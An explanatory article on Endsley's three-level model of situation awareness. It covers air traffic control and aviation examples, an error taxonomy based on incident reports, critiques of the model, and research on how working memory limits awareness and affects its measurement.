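# Situation awareness in human factors: Endsley's model and the role of memory

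## What situation awareness is and the memory terms needed to discuss it

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation: what is there, what it means for the task, and what will probably happen next. Pilots, anaesthetists, power-plant operators and drivers in heavy traffic all need it. The term is used in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and how to design machines to suit them. The most widely used account of SA is by Mica Endsley, an American industrial engineer who later became Chief Scientist of the US Air Force.

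Endsley published a definition of situation awareness in 1988 and has kept to it. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, applied it to controllers who handle aircraft cruising between airports. The definition has three levels. Level 1 is the perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time ...", Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

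The "elements" are the things that matter to the job, and their condition and movement. For en route controllers, Endsley and Rodgers list aircraft, weather, pilots' requests, emergencies, active runways and failed equipment, among other things. A factory operator's list would include machines, parts and backlogs. Nobody can therefore judge how good a person's SA is without first working out what their job requires them to know.

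For an air traffic controller, the "volume of time and space" is bounded by the sector, the block of airspace the controller is responsible for. Some aircraft in the sector deserve more attention than others at any moment. Endsley and Rodgers insist that the secondary aircraft still matter, because a controller needs to know a little about them to notice when they need more attention. They cite a near collision between two wide-body airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller knew that the two might conflict but became absorbed in lesser tasks, stopped following the pair and did not mention them to the relief controller. One of the pilots avoided the collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people.

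Even knowledge of the present depends on some record of the past. A controller, for example, can tell how fast an aircraft is turning only by comparing its current heading with its heading a moment ago.

Comprehension means understanding what the elements mean for one's goals. Endsley gives a military example in a chapter of the conference volume *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994). A pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place should understand what that formation indicates about their objectives. Projection means using this understanding to foresee what will happen. An air traffic controller who foresees that aircraft will come too close together also has to foresee which airspace will be free for rerouting them and whether the new route would create a conflict elsewhere. Projection gives people time to choose a good course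 of action.

### From fighter pilots to a research field

Military aircrews valued situation awareness long before anyone studied it, and Endsley traces this back to the First World War. US Air Force pilots returning from Korea and Vietnam reportedly used the term for what decided a dogfight. The winner was usually the pilot who anticipated the opponent's next move a fraction of a second sooner. In the early 1980s the idea entered civil aircraft design as engineers replaced separate electromechanical instruments with integrated displays, partly to give airline crews a better grasp of their situation.

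Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-Science*, plotted how often the term "situation awareness" appears in Google's collection of digitised text. They found almost no use of it before 1988, when Endsley and a few others published their first papers on it, and a steep rise afterwards. But when Gilson and colleagues brought researchers together in Orlando in February 1993, the editors remarked that the term seemed to mean something different to almost everyone. Lloyd Hitchcock, a consultant who worked on air traffic control, went through the definitions then in use and found SA described as knowledge of one's surroundings in light of a mission, as a skill, and as a "sixth sense". Participants agreed that the concept was important but complained that they had little data to support their theories and no agreed measures.

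Endsley presented an early version of the theory at that conference and published it in full in 1995, in a special issue of the journal *Human Factors*, with a companion paper on measurement. Military interest was high that year. *Situational Awareness* (1996) records a symposium of 27 papers and 140 delegates that AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, held in Brussels in April 1995. Researchers have since applied the concept to road and rail transport, medicine, sport, process control and the emergency services. Stanton and colleagues call the three-level model undoubtedly the most popular theory of SA, but add that no definition is universally accepted. Some later theorists doubt that SA is located in an individual's mind at all.

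### Two aircraft and a crossing point

To illustrate the levels, suppose an air traffic controller is watching two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing routes. The first is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and flies at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour). The second is 36 nautical miles from it and flies at 432 knots.

At Level 1 the controller knows each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, heading and groundspeed, and whether it is climbing or descending. None of these facts is alarming. The second aircraft might seem likely to reach the crossing first because it is nearer, but it is also slower.

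At Level 2 the controller considers the two aircraft together, in relation to the goal of keeping them apart. Endsley and Rodgers include at this level the current separation between aircraft and the difference between that separation and the prescribed limit. The limit comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, whose *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets a usual minimum of 5 miles between en route aircraft below flight level 600, or roughly 60,000 feet. Controllers can instead separate aircraft by height, and the aviation magazine *Flying* gives 1,000 feet as the standard distance. These two aircraft share an altitude, so they have no vertical separation. If their routes cross at a right angle, the horizontal gap is now √(40² + 36²), or about 54 miles. The controller therefore understands that the pair is well within the rules for now, that this depends entirely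 on horizontal distance, and that the distance is shrinking.

Level 3 takes a little arithmetic. At 480 knots the first aircraft covers 8 miles a minute, so it will reach the crossing in 40 ÷ 8 = 5 minutes. At 432 knots the second covers 7.2 miles a minute, so it will also reach the crossing in 36 ÷ 7.2 = 5 minutes, at the same height as the first. Endsley and Rodgers include "time until convergence?" among the questions a controller must answer when assessing separation.

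But the controller has less than five minutes to act. After *t* minutes, each aircraft has covered *t*/5 of its distance to the crossing point, so the gap between them is about 54 × (1 − *t*/5) miles. It drops below the 5-mile minimum after roughly four and a half minutes. A different crossing angle would change the starting gap and this deadline, but the aircraft would still arrive at the same time. The projection assumes that neither pilot turns, climbs or changes speed.

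A person can reach one level of situation awareness without reaching the next. Endsley and Rodgers note that a novice controller might perceive the same elements as an experienced one and still fail to put them together. In this case, the novice could correctly recite both speeds and both distances without realizing that anything was wrong.

### What Endsley leaves outside the term

Endsley uses "situation awareness" only for a state, the knowledge a person has at a given moment. She calls the processes that produce this knowledge "situation assessment." The controller assesses the situation by scanning the radar display, checking a flight strip or asking a pilot for a speed. The resulting knowledge, such as that the two aircraft will meet in five minutes, is situation awareness.

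The distinction is useful in practice. Endsley and Rodgers wanted to establish what en route controllers need to know, whatever their equipment, so they ignored whether a controller would get a given fact from the radar, a paper strip or a colleague. They interviewed eight instructors from the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City and worked down from each goal of the job to the questions it raises, and then to the information that would answer them. They compared the result with seven videotaped simulations and sent a draft back to the instructors for correction. The distinction is less clear while a controller is working, because what people already know guides where they look next, and several of the researchers whom Hitchcock reviewed treated SA as a process or a skill.

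Endsley also separates SA from the decision that follows it and from the resulting performance. A controller may have good SA, knowing that the two aircraft will converge, and still get a bad result by turning one of them into the path of a third. Poor SA can also precede a good result, as when a controller misses the conflict but happens to resolve it by clearing one aircraft to climb because its pilot wants smoother air.

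Endsley's example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The crew had confusing identification signals and lacked correct information about the aircraft's changes in altitude, and they took it to be hostile. Given that belief, the right course was to warn the aircraft off and fire if it did not respond, which they did. Endsley attributes the error to what they believed about the aircraft rather than to the choice they made. If that is right, better information about the aircraft would have helped, but more training in when to fire probably would not have.

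The separation also prevents a circular explanation, in which an investigator infers from an accident that the operator had lost awareness and then cites that loss as the cause. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept's practical value and singles out the distinction between awareness and choice or action for discussion. The two are still related. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study by Mogford and Tansley in which SA correlated positively with performance in an air traffic control simulator, as one would expect if awareness informs decisions but does not fully determine them.

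Finally, SA is knowledge of the changing situation, as distinct from static knowledge. A controller learns in training that en route aircraft must be 5 miles apart, and this rule doesn't change from day to day, whereas knowing that two particular aircraft are going to break it is SA. Endsley and Rodgers found both kinds of knowledge in their interviews, but removed rules, procedures and other fixed facts, such as the number of airports in the area, from their final list.

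Some facts about rules do belong to the situation. The FAA minimum rises to 10 miles at or above flight level 600 and can fall to 3 miles at lower altitudes under certain conditions, including that the preferred sensor is giving reliable targets. A controller knows these conditions from training but has to find out whether they currently hold. Endsley and Rodgers similarly include "restrictions in effect" and changes to standard procedures on their list.

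The situation can also include a person's own state. For a pilot, the altitude of their own aircraft is as much a Level 1 fact as the altitude of the one ahead. Nagel, quoted in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990), begins a list of what an airline pilot must keep track of with the location, performance, altitude and power setting of the pilot's own aircraft. Endsley likewise includes the motion of a driver's own car among the things the driver must perceive.

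The vehicle or system that someone operates is plainly part of the situation, but the condition of the operator's own mind and body is a borderline case. Endsley and Rodgers excluded the controller's fatigue and capabilities because they considered these outside the external environment. Yet their final list includes the effect of traffic on the controller's workload, and the demands of the sector compared with the controller's capabilities.

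### The vocabulary of memory

Working memory holds and manipulates the small amount of information a person is currently using. A controller reads 480 knots off the display and uses working memory to keep that speed in mind while working out the time to the crossing. People also use it to add up a bill without writing anything down.

Long-term memory is the large, lasting store of facts, skills and past events. Psychologists often distinguish two parts. Episodic memory holds particular events a person took part in, such as a pilot's complaint about turbulence twenty minutes ago, and semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the 5-mile rule. Richard Pew, in a chapter of the volume that Gilson and colleagues edited, borrowed both terms from Sanford and Garrod's theory of reading. He used "episodic memory" more narrowly, to mean the complete record of what an operator has brought to mind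 or worked out during the current run of the task. Wickens relates the distinction between working memory and long-term memory to how fast the information changes.

A schema is an organized pattern in long-term memory for a type of thing or situation, with slots for the particulars. An experienced controller might have one for crossing conflicts, with slots for the two aircraft, the altitude they share, the crossing point and the time each will take to reach it. The schema describes crossing conflicts in general, and it represents a specific conflict only when the controller fills the slots with details from current traffic.

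A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works and behaves over time. A controller's mental model of air traffic includes how quickly a heavy jet can climb, how a headwind affects groundspeed, and how long a pilot usually takes to carry out an instruction. Unlike a schema, a mental model represents how the system works, so a controller can use it to work out what would happen if an aircraft slowed down, even in an arrangement of traffic they have never seen.

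A situation model is a person's representation of the system's current state, such as two particular aircraft at a particular altitude, five minutes from the same point. Endsley equates it with situation awareness, and air traffic controllers call it "the picture". Older texts can mislead because Endsley and Rodgers describe the picture as the controller's "mental model of the situation", by which they mean the situation model. The most obvious difference between the two is that a mental model lasts longer. A controller who goes home at the end of a shift keeps the mental model, while the relief controller, who already has a mental model, needs a briefing to acquire the picture.

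## How the three levels are formed and how they fail

Endsley's full account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), explains how a person gets from observing a busy scene to forecasting what will happen in it. Most of the parts came from existing psychology. Endsley's contribution was to describe how sensing, attention, memory and goals work together when the scene keeps changing and the person has a job to do. Investigators can also use the account to sort errors, because each part can fail in its own way.

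### From the senses to a forecast

The first stage, which psychologists call preattentive processing, happens before a person pays attention to anything. The senses take in much of the scene at once and pick out simple properties, such as colour, movement, rough shape and which objects are close together. This is fast but yields little meaning. On a radar display, it can make one flashing label stand out among forty steady ones, but the controller still has to look at the label to read it.

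Looking takes attention, and nobody has enough to follow everything in a complex task. Endsley treats limited attention and limited working memory as the two main constraints on SA. Experienced operators cope by shifting their attention in a learned pattern, checking the most important and fastest-changing information most often. A pilot on final approach looks at airspeed every few seconds but rarely at the fuel gauge. Stress or a single absorbing problem can reduce this pattern to one or two sources, which Endsley calls attentional narrowing.

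In Endsley's model, perception includes classification. A pilot who glances out of the window sees an airliner of a certain type rather than a white shape with wings, and the categories come from long-term memory. Someone who knows more categories therefore perceives more, even at Level 1. A new controller may see two aircraft on the display where an experienced one sees a light propeller aircraft with a jet closing on it from behind. Classification also supplies facts that the person did not see, such as roughly how fast that type of jet can climb. If the person misidentifies the type, those facts will be wrong too.

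At Level 2, comprehension, the person combines the elements and works out what they mean for the current goal. Suppose an airliner has 3,000 kilograms of fuel left and burns 40 kilograms a minute, so it can stay in the air for 75 minutes. The quantity and the burn rate are Level 1 facts. If reaching the destination and then diverting to another airport would take 40 minutes, and the crew must keep 30 minutes in reserve, they have 5 minutes to spare. The crew comprehend the situation when they recognize that this margin is thin. That judgment depends on their goal as well as the fuel. If an engine caught fire and they wanted only to reach a runway ten minutes away, the same fuel would be ample.

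Projection, or Level 3, extends this understanding into the future. If a controller tells the crew to expect a 20-minute delay, they can foresee that accepting it would leave them 15 minutes short of the reserve. To do this, they need to know the current situation and how it is changing, and they need a mental model good enough to work out the consequences. Wickens discusses Level 3 separately because it is both important and difficult.

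### Goals and warnings

A person's goals affect every step in forming situation awareness. In Endsley's model, the current goal determines which mental model the person uses, which information they look for and how they interpret what they find. This top-down, or goal-driven, processing makes limited attention workable, since a pilot without a goal would have no reason to look at one dial before another.

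Endsley illustrates the opposite direction with an engine warning. A pilot is navigating, and this goal directs attention to position, heading and the next point on the route. Then an engine warning appears, which the pilot was not looking for but notices because it is bright or loud. The pilot's goal is now to deal with the engine. Oil pressure, which hardly mattered a minute ago, becomes urgent, and so does the distance to the nearest runway. Psychologists call this bottom-up, or data-driven, processing because the incoming information determines the goal.

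People need to alternate between pursuing their current goal and responding to cues around them. A pilot who attended only to information relevant to the current goal would miss signs that it was out of date, while one who followed every light and sound would never finish a calculation. Designers have to consider both problems, because people won't change goals when they should if an alarm is too faint, and alarms that sound for trivial reasons keep interrupting important work.

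Crews do get stuck on a goal. NASA describes a DC-9 airliner that landed with its wheels up. The crew had not switched the hydraulic pumps to high, so the landing gear did not come down. They surely knew that the position of the gear matters on every landing, but they were preoccupied with getting an unstable approach under control and did not notice the problem.

Even a large object can fail to draw attention. Fischer, Haines and Price, in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (1980), had airline pilots land in a simulator, sometimes with a display that projected flight data onto their view ahead. On one approach, another aircraft moved onto the runway. Some pilots never saw it and continued to land. They were looking almost straight at it, but their attention was on the flight data, and aircraft very rarely pull out in front of a landing airliner.

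### Expectations and time

The runway study suggests that people perceive partly what they expect. Endsley drew here on laboratory work that includes Michael Posner's experiments on attention. In a typical version, a person looks at the centre of a screen, sees an arrow pointing left or right to the side where a light will probably appear, and presses a key when the light comes on. Compared with trials without an arrow, people respond faster when the light appears on the expected side and more slowly when it appears on the other.

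The same trade-off occurs at work. A pilot who expects clearance to descend to 10,000 feet will understand it quickly over a noisy radio, but may also hear 10,000 when the controller says 11,000. In Endsley's model, expectations come from the person's mental model, prior experience, instructions and what other people have told them. A pre-flight briefing therefore changes what a crew later perceives, usually for the better.

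Expectations also affect comprehension. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the crew ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure in the well to check that oil and gas were not pushing in. The guide to SA on the website Human Factors 101 notes that the crew strongly expected the test to succeed. It argues that their inaccurate mental model influenced what information they sought and how they read it, and that the result reinforced the model. The crew had the readings but explained an abnormal pressure in a way that fitted a sealed well.

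In Endsley's model, a person has to keep renewing SA because knowledge goes out of date. A controller's picture of the traffic may be accurate at noon and dangerously wrong two minutes later, even though the controller has forgotten nothing. Time is also part of what a person needs to know. A crew with 5 spare minutes of fuel has to know how long they have before they must decide, and a rough answer is more useful than an exact one that comes too late.

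People also decide what to attend to partly by how soon it will matter. A controller can safely give little thought to two aircraft that may conflict in half an hour if another pair will conflict in four minutes. The risk is that the controller will fail to return to the later conflict. When time is short, people tend to settle on an interpretation before they have looked at all the evidence, and so stop the search that might have corrected it.

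### Sorting the errors

Endsley turned the model into a taxonomy that groups errors by the level at which SA first goes wrong. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley applied it to reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots and others report incidents voluntarily, and the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. Jones and Endsley classified 262 SA errors from 143 incidents.

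| Level | What went wrong | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The information was not available | 13.0% |
| 1 | The information was hard to detect or distinguish | 11.1% |
| 1 | The information was available but the person did not attend to it | 35.1% |
| 1 | The person misperceived the information | 8.7% |
| 1 | The person perceived the information and then forgot it | 8.4% |
| 2 | The person had no mental model, or an incomplete one | 6.9% |
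| 2 | The person used the wrong mental model | 6.5% |
| 2 | The person relied too much on default values | 4.6% |
| 2 | Other | 2.3% |
| 3 | The person had no mental model, or an incomplete one | 0.4% |
| 3 | The person assumed too readily that a trend would continue | 1.1% |
| 3 | Other | 1.9% |

Level 1 accounts for about 76% of the errors, Level 2 for 20% and Level 3 for about 3%. The largest category, at 35%, is failure to attend to available information. Endsley attributes such failures to omission, distraction, attentional narrowing and heavy workload. A new instrument would do little for these pilots unless it also helped them look at the right information at the right time.

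In about a quarter of the errors, the information was missing or hard to make out. The same problem arose outside aviation at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a storage tank overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded. According to Human Factors 101, operators could not view the contents of several tanks at once, and the refineries supplying the depot sometimes changed the flow rate without the staff knowing. Even attentive operators could not have perceived a change that nobody reported and no display showed.

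Jones and Endsley count forgetting (8.4%) as a Level 1 error because the person lacks the information when they need it, just as if they had never perceived it.

The difference between the two kinds of mental-model error at Level 2 matters for training. A pilot new to an automated cockpit may have no idea what a certain mode does. A pilot who has changed aircraft types may apply a clear idea of the old aircraft to the new one, where it is wrong, and may be slower to notice the error because the readings seem to make sense. Missing models accounted for 6.9% of the errors and wrong models for 6.5%. Another 4.6% involved relying too heavily on a default value, which is what a person assumes without specific information, such as that a flight will get its usual runway. People use defaults because they are mostly right.

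The pattern is similar in accidents. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), Endsley's lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, reports a review of accidents at major airlines from 1989 to 1992. SA problems were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. Endsley identified 32 SA errors in these accidents, of which 72% were at Level 1, 22% at Level 2 and 6% at Level 3. The sample is small, but the reports came from professional investigators who had physical evidence and flight recordings. A NASA review of accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board had attributed to crew error independently supports the importance of attention. Nearly half of those accidents involved lapses of attention associated with interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task.

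Comprehension errors have a much larger share in medicine than in aviation. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (2016) applied the taxonomy to reports from a medical incident system and found SA errors in 81.5% of the cases. The errors were in perception in 38% of all cases, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12%. One possible reason for the difference from aviation is that an anaesthetist has to infer the patient's condition from indirect signs, whereas a pilot can read the altitude directly from an altimeter. If so, the figure of 76% describes flying in the late twentieth century and should not be applied to other work.

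Endsley found that in 26.6% of accidents the crew made a poor decision although they seemed to have adequate SA for it. If this share and the 88% refer to the same accidents, the two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. That is quite possible, as a crew can lose track of one thing, recover, and then choose badly about something they understand. The 26.6% figure supports Endsley's decision to separate awareness from choice. Better displays are of limited use in these cases, because a crew that already understands the danger and continues anyway needs something else, such as different training or less pressure to arrive on time.

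### The limits of incident reports

These percentages are shares of the errors that people reported and analysts recognized, not rates. Nobody knows how many times pilots failed to check an instrument in the same years without consequence, so we cannot use the 35% to estimate how likely such a lapse is or how often it leads to harm. Reporting is voluntary, and the offer of immunity gives pilots more reason to report a clear violation, such as flying through an assigned altitude, than a misunderstanding that broke no rule.

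People can also report only the errors they eventually discovered. A pilot who missed an altitude call will probably hear about it from the controller, but one who misjudged how a storm would develop and happened to avoid it may never learn of the mistake. This could make projection errors look rarer than they are. Earlier failures probably also help keep the share at Level 3 small, because a pilot who never saw the other aircraft had no chance to project its path badly.

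Hindsight is another problem. Nobody measured the pilot's awareness at the time, so the analyst relies on the reporter's account. The reporter reconstructs what they were thinking from memory, already knowing how the incident ended. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error quoted by Human Factors 101, calls "loss of situation awareness" "analytically nothing more than a post hoc judgment" that we now know more than the people involved did then. This criticism is fair when a report offers the phrase as its whole explanation. It applies less to Jones and Endsley, who ask which information was missing and why, but their answers still depend on the same reconstructed accounts.

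The data are good evidence that failures to notice available information are common among reported incidents, and the accident reviews support this conclusion. The data are weak evidence for the exact proportions, and weaker still for the claim that pilots are good at projection.

### Do the levels have to come in order?

Stanton, Salmon and their co-workers have objected that the three-level model implies a fixed sequence in which a person first perceives, then understands, then predicts. If the model does imply this, it is wrong, because projection can also lead to perception. A controller who has just heard that a thunderstorm is closing an airport can foresee a queue of diverted aircraft before any of them has turned, and will start looking for them on the display.

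The wording of the 1995 paper gives the critics some support. Endsley writes that "the first step in achieving SA is to perceive" the relevant elements, and that comprehension is "based on a synthesis of disjointed Level 1 elements". Projection comes from knowing the elements and comprehending the situation, "both Level 1 and Level 2 SA". The paper's main diagram shows the levels side by side in numerical order. A reader who saw only these passages and the diagram could reasonably take the levels for stages in a process.

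In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) replied that the criticisms of the model rest on misunderstandings, and that the levels are ascending but not strictly linear. "Ascending" means that each level represents better SA than the one below. Someone who understands the situation has better SA than someone who can only read out the numbers, and someone who can also foresee what comes next has better SA still. This ranking does not imply that a person acquires the knowledge in that order. Wickens agreed that the claims Endsley listed as fallacies were fallacies.

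The 1995 paper mostly bears this out. It describes goals and mental models directing the search for information, which they could not do if perception always came first. It also allows for default values, which let a person understand and project a situation while some of the Level 1 facts are missing. The error taxonomy depends on this, because over-reliance on defaults can be a Level 2 error only if people sometimes reach Level 2 without perceiving everything they ideally would. The critics are therefore wrong about the model as a whole, although they are right about several sentences in the paper.

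Endsley does seem committed to a weaker form of dependence, in which the higher levels need some perceived information. The controller who foresees the diversions has perceived the news of the storm. Without any such information, the controller would be guessing about a typical day rather than being aware of this one. The levels are ordered in this sense even when the person's attention moves back and forth between them.

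The error statistics are hard to interpret because the levels influence each other in both directions. Suppose a pilot wrongly believes that the autopilot is holding altitude and so doesn't check the altimeter. An analyst could record this as a failure to attend to available information, at Level 1, or as the use of a wrong mental model, at Level 2. Both descriptions are correct, and the second explains the first. An analyst who looks for the earliest level at which something went wrong will choose Level 1. Some of the 76% of errors recorded at Level 1 may therefore have been caused by misunderstandings at Level 2.

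## Working memory as a limit on situation awareness

Forgetting accounts for only 8.4% of the errors that Jones and Endsley classified, but working memory probably limits situation awareness more than that figure suggests. A pilot with too much to keep in mind may stop checking an instrument or fail to work out what two readings mean together, and an analyst would not classify either error as forgetting.

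Endsley, Wickens and Martin Fracker, a US Air Force researcher, have all treated working memory as a bottleneck. In Endsley's account, a person who gets no help from long-term memory has to use working memory to combine new information with old, understand it, project it forward, choose an action and keep the plan in mind while carrying it out. These tasks all compete for the same small store. Wickens considered projection especially demanding because it requires holding in mind the present situation, the future one, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the future situation.

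Fracker's *A Theory of Situation Assessment* pointed out in 1988 that more working memory would always mean better situation awareness only if people had to keep every critical fact in it at all times. A pilot who recognizes a familiar pattern can take many of the details from a schema in long-term memory. When no schema fits, the pilot has to attend to more of the scene, retrieve several schemas that partly fit, hold information from all of them in working memory and merge it into one assessment. Fracker blames this overload for people's tendency to attend to whichever cue stands out most and to treat all cues as if they were equally reliable. He therefore expected working memory to matter more for novices than for highly trained pilots.

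### Counting the load

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind. Later estimates are nearer four when people cannot group or rehearse the items.

At Level 1, the controller needs six facts about each aircraft, from its identity to whether it is climbing or descending. With two aircraft, the twelve facts are too many to hold in working memory, but the display keeps showing them, so the controller can look again when they need one.

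At Level 2 the controller works out that the two aircraft share an altitude, how far apart they are, and that the gap is shrinking. These conclusions fit together easily, and the controller can keep them in mind as a single thought, that the pair is legally separated for now but closing.

Level 3 is harder. Suppose the controller does the arithmetic mentally. After calculating that the first aircraft will arrive in 5 minutes, they have to remember that time while they look up the second aircraft's distance and speed, convert the speed to miles a minute and divide. At the busiest moment they are holding in mind the first arrival time, the second aircraft's distance and converted speed, and the reason for the calculation. If a pilot calls on the radio just then, the controller may forget the first arrival time, which a basic radar display doesn't show.

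The answer also goes out of date. Thirty seconds later, the aircraft are 36 and 32.4 miles from the crossing point, and five minutes has become four and a half. The controller has to remember both the result and when they calculated it.

Choosing an action then requires more projections. Say the controller considers slowing the second aircraft to 384 knots, or 6.4 miles a minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point after 5 minutes, the second will have covered 32 of its 36 miles. The two will be 4 miles apart, which is still too close. The controller has to make this new projection while remembering the original one and the deadline, and then do the same for another option.

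The exact count depends on what one treats as a single item, and an experienced controller might see the conflict without calculating anything. But the levels would probably rank in the same order however one counted, because most of what the controller needs at Level 1 stays on the display, while they have to hold most of what they produce at Level 3 in memory.

### How operators lighten the load

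In a 1999 handbook chapter on SA, Francis Durso and Scott Gronlund listed four ways operators reduce the burden on working memory. One is to prioritize by urgency. This works only if the operator returns in time to whatever they put aside, which the controller of the DC-10 and the L-1011 did not do.

Operators also chunk, or group several items into one. Five aircraft following each other to the same airport at the same speed can become a single "stream", with one altitude and one speed to remember instead of five of each. If one aircraft slows down, the controller may go on thinking of it as part of the group.

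A third way is to keep only the gist. A controller may remember that one aircraft is "well above" another without remembering that it is at 34,000 feet. That is enough for most decisions, but not for judging whether two aircraft will pass 4 miles apart or 6. It also creates a problem for researchers, because a controller who has kept only the gist will fail a question about the exact altitude even though they know everything they need.

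Operators arrange their surroundings so that they have less to remember. Controllers who work with paper flight strips can push one out of line to mark a flight that needs attention, and pilots set a movable marker on the airspeed dial instead of memorizing the landing speed. A display that draws a line to where each aircraft will be in five minutes saves controllers from having to project its position mentally, as well as from having to remember it.

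Because of these habits, two people with quite different working memories can have equally good SA, which makes working memory's limit on SA harder to detect.

### Do people with more working memory have better awareness?

If working memory limits SA, people with more of it should on average have better SA. Psychologists usually measure working memory capacity with span tests, in which a person stores some items while processing others. In an operation span test, for example, the person solves arithmetic problems while remembering letters shown between them. An air traffic controller does something similar when holding one arrival time in mind while working out another.

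Some of the earliest evidence came from drivers. Gugerty and Tirre (1996), in *Situation Awareness: A Validation Study*, tested people's SA in a driving simulator on a personal computer. People's scores correlated with their working memory and psychomotor ability (skill at coordinating movement with perception), and predicted how well they drove in a more realistic simulator.

Later driving studies had conflicting results. Kaber, Jin and colleagues (2016) review two of them in *The effect of driver cognitive abilities and distractions on situation awareness*. In 1999 Tirre and Gugerty again found that working memory mattered, along with time-sharing and visual skills. In 2001 Cheryl Bolstad found that visual processing correlated with drivers' SA but working memory did not, in either moderately or highly complex traffic. Kaber and colleagues suggest that parts of driving, such as keeping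 in lane, become automatic and no longer need working memory.

Their own experiment put 16 people in a driving simulator for runs of about 12 minutes. On each run a parked car pulled out 45 metres ahead, leaving the driver just over two seconds to react at the expected speed. In half the runs the drivers also did sums over a hand-held phone. Working memory and visual skills appeared to support SA after the hazard. But a correlation across 16 people has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect only strong relationships and tends to exaggerate the ones it detects.

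Gutzwiller (2011), in *Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness*, tested a much larger sample of 99 novices to find out which levels of SA depend on working memory. The participants took three working-memory tests, which Gutzwiller combined into one score. They then did one task that measured attention and perception (Level 1) and another that measured how well they responded to future events (Level 3). Working memory predicted Level 3 but not Level 1. Gutzwiller and Benjamin Clegg, the thesis adviser, published on the same question in 2013, using a simulated firefighting task to test Level 3.

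One would expect this pattern from the two aircraft, where perception relies on the display and projection relies on memory. However, the Level 3 measure was indirect. Gutzwiller inferred projection from performance, which a good working memory could improve in other ways, such as by helping people remember their plan.

Pilots are a harder test because they can rely on their training. In *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise on Pilots' Situation Awareness*, Çak (2011) had 36 pilots of varying expertise fly a demanding scenario in a simulator. Çak measured SA both offline, by interrupting the flight to ask questions, and online, by asking questions while the flight continued. Working memory and expertise together explained 58% of the variation in the offline scores, but this combined figure does not show how much each contributed. Expertise, divided attention and the ability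 to suppress a habitual response explained 52% of the variation in the online scores. A 2020 journal article by Çak and two co-authors has the same title.

Another study of pilots gave less support to the idea that working memory limits SA. In *How Personality, Intelligence, and Working Memory Predict Situation Awareness and Flight Performance* (2019), 43 pilots flew for 15 minutes and answered six questions about their situation. Fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), two personality traits and SA in an air traffic control game predicted their SA in flight, but working memory did not. However, six questions give only a coarse measure of SA, and the contribution of working memory may have been hard to separate from that of fluid intelligence because the two overlap.

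The most recent and by far the largest body of evidence concerns flying in general. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, pooled 87 results from 31 studies of pilots and trainees. Working memory had a correlation of about 0.40 with flight performance, which means it accounts for about 16% of the differences in performance between pilots. Perception and multitasking had almost the same correlation, so working memory looks like one of several important abilities rather than the main limit on performance.

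These results provide little evidence about SA itself. Most of the outcomes were measures of flying, such as how closely pilots held an altitude, and the category that Huang and colleagues call situation awareness also includes decisions and radio communication. Working memory may matter more for that category (p = 0.0503), but adding such interactions did not improve the statistical model as a whole, and Huang and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

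### Hidden and visible displays

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure SA. In SAGAT, the most common method, the experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation. A person who understood the situation before the freeze can still get an answer wrong because they forgot it before they were asked. Working memory could therefore raise SAGAT scores in two ways, by helping people build SA or by helping them remember enough to answer.

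In *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* (2007), Gonzalez and Wimisberg measured situation awareness and working memory in 36 volunteers who ran a simulated water plant. The volunteers had to pump water through 23 connected tanks before various deadlines, with no more than five pumps working at once. Each person played 18 rounds over three days. Twice in each round, the simulation stopped for two minutes of questions, such as which pumps were active (perception), which three tanks held the most water (comprehension) and how much water the player would fail to deliver (projection). The display went blank during the questions for 17 volunteers and stayed visible for the other 19. Everyone also took a working memory span test that involved remembering which way a series of rotated letters pointed.

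| Questions about | Correct, display hidden | Correct, display visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 33% | 43% |
| Projection | 44% | 46% |
| All questions | 39% | 57% |

Hiding the display had a large effect on perception scores and almost none on projection scores. That makes sense, because the display showed only the current state of the tanks, and the player had to work out their future state with or without it.

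The span test predicted SA scores when the display was hidden (a correlation of about 0.66) but did not do so reliably when it was visible (about 0.22). This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears that SAGAT is partly a memory test, though people often cite it as proof. Two correlations do not necessarily differ significantly just because only one of them is significant. When Gonzalez and Wimisberg tested directly whether the effect of hiding the display depended on working memory, they found no significant interaction. By the standard test for comparing two correlations, groups this small would show a gap at least this large about one time in eight even if there were no real difference.

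Still, other studies suggest the same. In Çak's study, working memory helped to explain the offline scores, while attention helped to explain the online ones instead. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*, predicted people's performance on an air traffic control selection test from a battery that included intelligence and working memory. Adding measures of SA improved the prediction only when they used SPAM, which leaves the displays visible and scores how fast people answer. One plausible reason is that a recall measure overlaps with the memory tests already in the battery, whereas SPAM measures something the battery doesn't, such as knowing where to look.

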